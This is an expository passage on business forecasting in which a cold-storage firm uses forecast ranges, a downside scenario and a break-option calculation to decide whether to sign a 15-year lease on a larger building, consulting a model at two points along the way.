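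The firm uses the corrected range in its budget, but the range can't show whether it should sign a 15-year lease on a larger building that needs 9,000 pallets to cover its costs. The model's 25th percentile forecast for next year is above that, at 9,200, but 40 one-year forecasts contain almost no information about extreme outcomes or later years. Even with a perfect 95th percentile forecast, only about two of the 40 outcomes would exceed it.

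So the firm writes down its official future, in which supermarkets keep renting cold storage, and asks the model how the site could end up with 6,000 pallets. In one answer, the largest customer moves 3,000 pallets to its own automated warehouse, and another customer removes 1,000 by having factories deliver straight to its shops. Staff talk to both customers and look for planning applications to check whether this could happen. They keep the scenario because it is possible and would make the lease a serious mistake, even though 6,000 is far below the forecast range.

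The scenario also suggests a change to the plan. For an extra $300,000 a year, the landlord will let the firm leave after five years. That costs $1.5 million over the five years and would save $12 million if both customers left in that time. Ignoring interest, the option is worth buying if the chance of that is above

1.5 / 12 = 12.5%

The firm now needs another, much narrower forecast. Its managers write down their own probabilities, then ask a model that hasn't seen the lease for its estimate. If all the answers are between 30% and 50%, the firm can buy the option without settling who is right, even allowing for models' tendency to exaggerate named risks. If they range from 5% to 20%, the disagreement could change the decision, so calling the customers again is worthwhile.
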